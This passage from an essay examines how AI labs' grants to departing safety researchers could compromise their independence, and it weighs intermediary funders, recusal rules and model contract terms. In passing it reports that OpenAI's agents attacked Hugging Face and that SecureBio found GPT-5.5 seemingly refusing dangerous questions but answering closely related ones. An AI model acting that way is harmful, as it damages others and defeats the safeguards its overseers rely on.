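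But if the lab decides who is qualified, it can exclude a harsh critic by calling them unqualified. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, run by the evaluation community, and a separate body to check the auditors' work. They also want safe harbours, which would protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practices. Accreditation takes time and money, though, and would probably favour established organisations over a lone researcher.

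Even if the rules are the same for every tester, a lab can still be more helpful to the ones it likes. Wider access also increases the risk of leaks. A lab might respond by giving everyone less access than it would have given one trusted former colleague, and the public could then lose some of the insight that made her worth sponsoring.

A lab could apply the same principle to the grants themselves by publishing a standard offer for departing safety researchers and making it to anyone who meets the criteria, including people it finds irritating. Among the safeguards here that leave the lab running the programme, only this one directly addresses the risk that the lab will choose its mildest critics. It would be expensive, though, and a lab would hesitate to fund someone it had just dismissed.

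### Letting someone else choose the recipients

An intermediary funder receives a company's money and independently decides who gets it. The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, comes close to this. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's $7.5 million contribution would let the fund support more already vetted projects in its current round. OpenAI says its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The company supplied about a fifth of the fund, which also has public, philanthropic and other industry backers.

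This makes it much harder for a lab to punish one person. Suppose a grantee of such a fund criticises OpenAI, and the criticism raises the chance that the company stops contributing by 20 percentage points. If the fund then had to drop a fifth of its projects at random, the grantee's risk of losing funding would rise by only 4 percentage points. The 20-point estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI would have to abandon a whole field of research to punish one critic.

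Some pressure remains, because the people running the fund may want OpenAI to give again. The institute also needs the labs' cooperation to test new AI models. The fund's subjects are technical, including game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, so a former employee's proposal to investigate how her old lab decides when to launch a model would probably not fit, however independent the selection was.

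The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 1980 to study air pollution, has relied on mixed funding for much longer. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry have traditionally each paid about half of its core budget. One committee of scientists oversees the research, a separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whichever side they favor. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two influential studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups had questioned the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed the original findings.

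An AI fund could copy some sensible features of the institute's design, though one good result doesn't prove that the institute has always been impartial. Carmakers pay as a group, so no company can easily retaliate against a scientist, and neither the industry nor the government can claim that the other side paid for the answer it wanted. An equivalent for AI safety would need steady public money. It would work better for studies of measurable questions, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request, than for essays about a company's culture.

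### The OpenAI Foundation and SecureBio

A charity connected to a lab is a much weaker intermediary. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit company and holds a significant stake in it, though it calls itself a separate nonprofit with its own charitable operations. One commenter on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the stake at 26 percent and counted nine people, including Altman, who sat on both boards.

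In 2026 the foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's detection division, which looks for new outbreaks by sequencing genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio's other division tests AI models, including OpenAI's. Discussions about the grant began while the foundation's main contact, Yo Shavit, still worked for OpenAI. The detection staff say that neither OpenAI nor the foundation gained any formal control over what SecureBio says about models, and that Shavit wanted to check that SecureBio's conflict-of-interest policies were strong enough.

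The staff openly discussed the remaining danger that the testing division might go easier on OpenAI to help the detection division get more money later, since the foundation has a stake in the company and their boards are nearly identical. SecureBio gives the two divisions separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. This makes it difficult for one to favour the other's donor, but employees of both may still want the whole organisation to prosper.

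In April 2026, SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while the foundation was still considering the grant. Leaders of SecureBio's testing division knew about the application but still published several concerns. The biggest was that the model sometimes seemed to refuse a dangerous question but then provided the information by answering a closely related one. The foundation later made the grant.

This is better evidence than a written policy, because SecureBio published the criticism while it stood to lose $17.2 million. It is still one case, told by the recipient, and nobody knows how the report would have read without the application. SecureBio's staff thought another tie was closer, since OpenAI itself had covered the cost of the GPT-5.5 assessment and no internal division separated that payment from the people doing the work.

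It is unclear whether FAR.AI's cap would count a grant from the OpenAI Foundation. The cap counts charities "acting on behalf of" AI developers, and the foundation would presumably say that it acts on its own behalf. A stricter rule would count any charity whose board largely overlaps with a lab's.

### Philanthropy that depends on lab shares

Besides AVERI and Sampura Research, Coefficient Giving supports other organisations that watch the labs. Stan reported that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists three Coefficient Giving grants in 2026, totalling about $26 million.

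Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. The projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public, and by late November only Anthropic had. The figure came from Coefficient Giving's own model, and The Next Web had not verified it. If the projection is even half right, much of the money for independent AI safety work could soon come from people who became rich through the labs.

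A lab can't cancel a grant that a philanthropist funds from lab shares, and the researcher who receives it has little reason to protect the share price. Suppose an unusually damaging essay lowers the value of those shares by 1 percent. If donors cut their giving in proportion, a nonprofit that receives $1 million a year from them loses $10,000 a year.

The conflict is more serious for proposals that would hurt the whole industry. A long halt to the development of advanced AI might halve the value of the labs, and so halve the donations. One researcher's essay is unlikely to cause a halt, so she still has little financial reason not to argue for one. The donors have more influence, because they choose whether to fund a campaign for a halt or technical research. A lab's grant mostly discourages ordinary criticism of the lab. Philanthropy funded by lab shares, by contrast, is unlikely to discourage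 that criticism, but it might underfund the most ambitious proposals for restraint.

Nothing in Stan's report suggests that Coefficient Giving has done this. Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence that Coefficient Giving's grantees can publish unwelcome findings. But when one funder supports so many groups, a researcher may worry about offending the funder instead of the lab. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, several of the best-known watchdogs would have to look for new funding at the same time.

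A severe safety failure could cause donors' lab shares to fall just when the public most needs independent investigators. Donors can reduce this risk by selling their shares early and holding ordinary investments, although Anthropic's lock-up prevents some of them from selling immediately. Rules about donors can also miss indirect ties. METR refuses gifts from lab employees but thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations, and that fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Refusing every donor with such a tie would remove much of the field's money.

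### Recusal and waiting periods

Recusal means staying out of decisions in which a person has a conflict of interest. It keeps the person's feelings from affecting the decision without having to change those feelings. Under the US ethics rule 5 CFR 2635.503, an official who received an unusual payment from a former employer before joining the government may not take part in a matter involving that employer for two years after the payment.

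The rule applies to a payment of more than $10,000 if the employer decided on it after learning that the person was being considered for a government job or had accepted one, and if it falls outside the employer's established pay or benefits. The rule could cover a special farewell gift but not an ordinary pension. The government can waive the requirement if the payment was too small to make a reasonable person doubt the official's impartiality.

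A lab's grant to a particular departing researcher closely resembles the payments this rule was written for. The grant is far larger than $10,000, and the recipient's next job might be to scrutinise the lab. If the same rule applied, each annual instalment would restart the two-year period, so a three-year grant paid in three instalments would bar the researcher from matters involving the lab for about four years. A single payment at the start would shorten that to two. The exception for established benefits is another argument for a standard offer to all departing safety researchers, since the lab would not have designed such an offer to win over a particular person.

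Paul Christiano's case shows how much of an official's work recusal can rule out. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later became a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. In 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. According to the foundation, he will recuse himself in his government role from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

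The breadth of the second part makes sense because a harsh evaluation of a competitor could help OpenAI, but it also keeps one of the government's most experienced people from the work he knows best. Christiano wrote that he held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and holds none now, so the conflict comes from his board role, not from shares.

Recusal does not address what Christiano says in public. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. Commenters discussed how far he had softened his tone because he was a director, though one found the post stark compared with his earlier writing. Another suggested that it might be fine for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice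 and work inside powerful institutions, as long as others stayed fully independent.

Ordinary recusal would be a bad rule for a sponsored critic because it would bar her from commenting on the lab that pays her. It suits formal roles better, such as leading an audit or advising a regulator. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditing organisations, in either direction. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, they suggest that recent lab employees work on a narrow technical part of an audit instead of leading it. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the lab, though they acknowledge that former employees of private companies can struggle to sell their shares at short notice.

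A one-sided version could work for sponsored researchers. A researcher could promise that for two years she won't vouch for the lab's safety, while remaining free to criticise it. As the example with Bayes' rule showed, sponsorship makes her reassurance less informative but reduces the value of her criticism much less.

### Model terms for a lab's grant

The terms below combine these safeguards into a hypothetical contract for a researcher who has left a lab and wants its support for three years of independent work. No lab appears to offer all of these terms.

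| Term | Risk it addresses | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The lab makes the same offer to every departing safety researcher who meets published criteria | The lab picks mild critics, or the grant feels like a personal favour | The exception for established benefits in the US ethics rule |
| The lab pays a fixed sum for all three years at the start, through an independent charity, and can recover it only after fraud | The lab stops paying after a criticism | The SEC's rule on former audit partners |
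| The lab makes no second grant directly to the researcher | Fear about renewal as the grant runs out | None found |
| The lab can't review, delay or own the work, and an outside referee settles disputes over confidential facts | The lab controls the work through the contract | SecureBio's limits on redaction, in part |
| The agreement has no non-disparagement clause, cancels any older one and is public | A legal promise of silence, or secret terms | OpenAI's releases of former employees in 2024, in part |
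| After the first grant, all AI companies together supply at most 10 percent of the budget, counting credits at list price | Dependence on the industry | FAR.AI's cap |
| The researcher gets early model access on the same terms as other qualified testers, and written reasons if the lab withdraws it | The lab uses access as a reward | The EU's code of practice |
| The researcher can sell shares in the lab on the same terms as current staff | The lab uses share sales as a reward | Vox's proposal to OpenAI in 2024, in part |
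| For two years the researcher neither leads a formal assessment of the lab nor vouches for its safety, but may criticise it | Gratitude and old friendships | The US ethics rule and the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend |

In its 2024 offer to Brundage, OpenAI promised not to review his work before publication, which met part of the fourth term. The offer isn't known to have met the rest of that term or any of the others.

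The ban on a second grant is probably the hardest term for a researcher to accept. It removes the fear of offending the lab as the first grant ends, but she must find new funding within three years. An intermediary funder could help, since the lab would not decide whether she received the money. If no such funder existed, she might have to close her organisation or go back to industry.

A lab that accepted these terms would get outside research, and perhaps more credibility than it would get from a conditional grant, because readers would have less reason to suspect the results. A lab that wanted gentler treatment would find the terms unattractive, so the researcher could learn something about a lab's motives from its response. A refusal would be weak evidence, though, since a lab might just not want to pay three years' costs in advance.

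Few departing researchers could get all nine terms. It is most valuable to insist on full payment at the start and a public agreement without a non-disparagement clause, because only the lab can grant these. The researcher doesn't need the lab's agreement to stop vouching for it, look for other donors or turn down a second grant.
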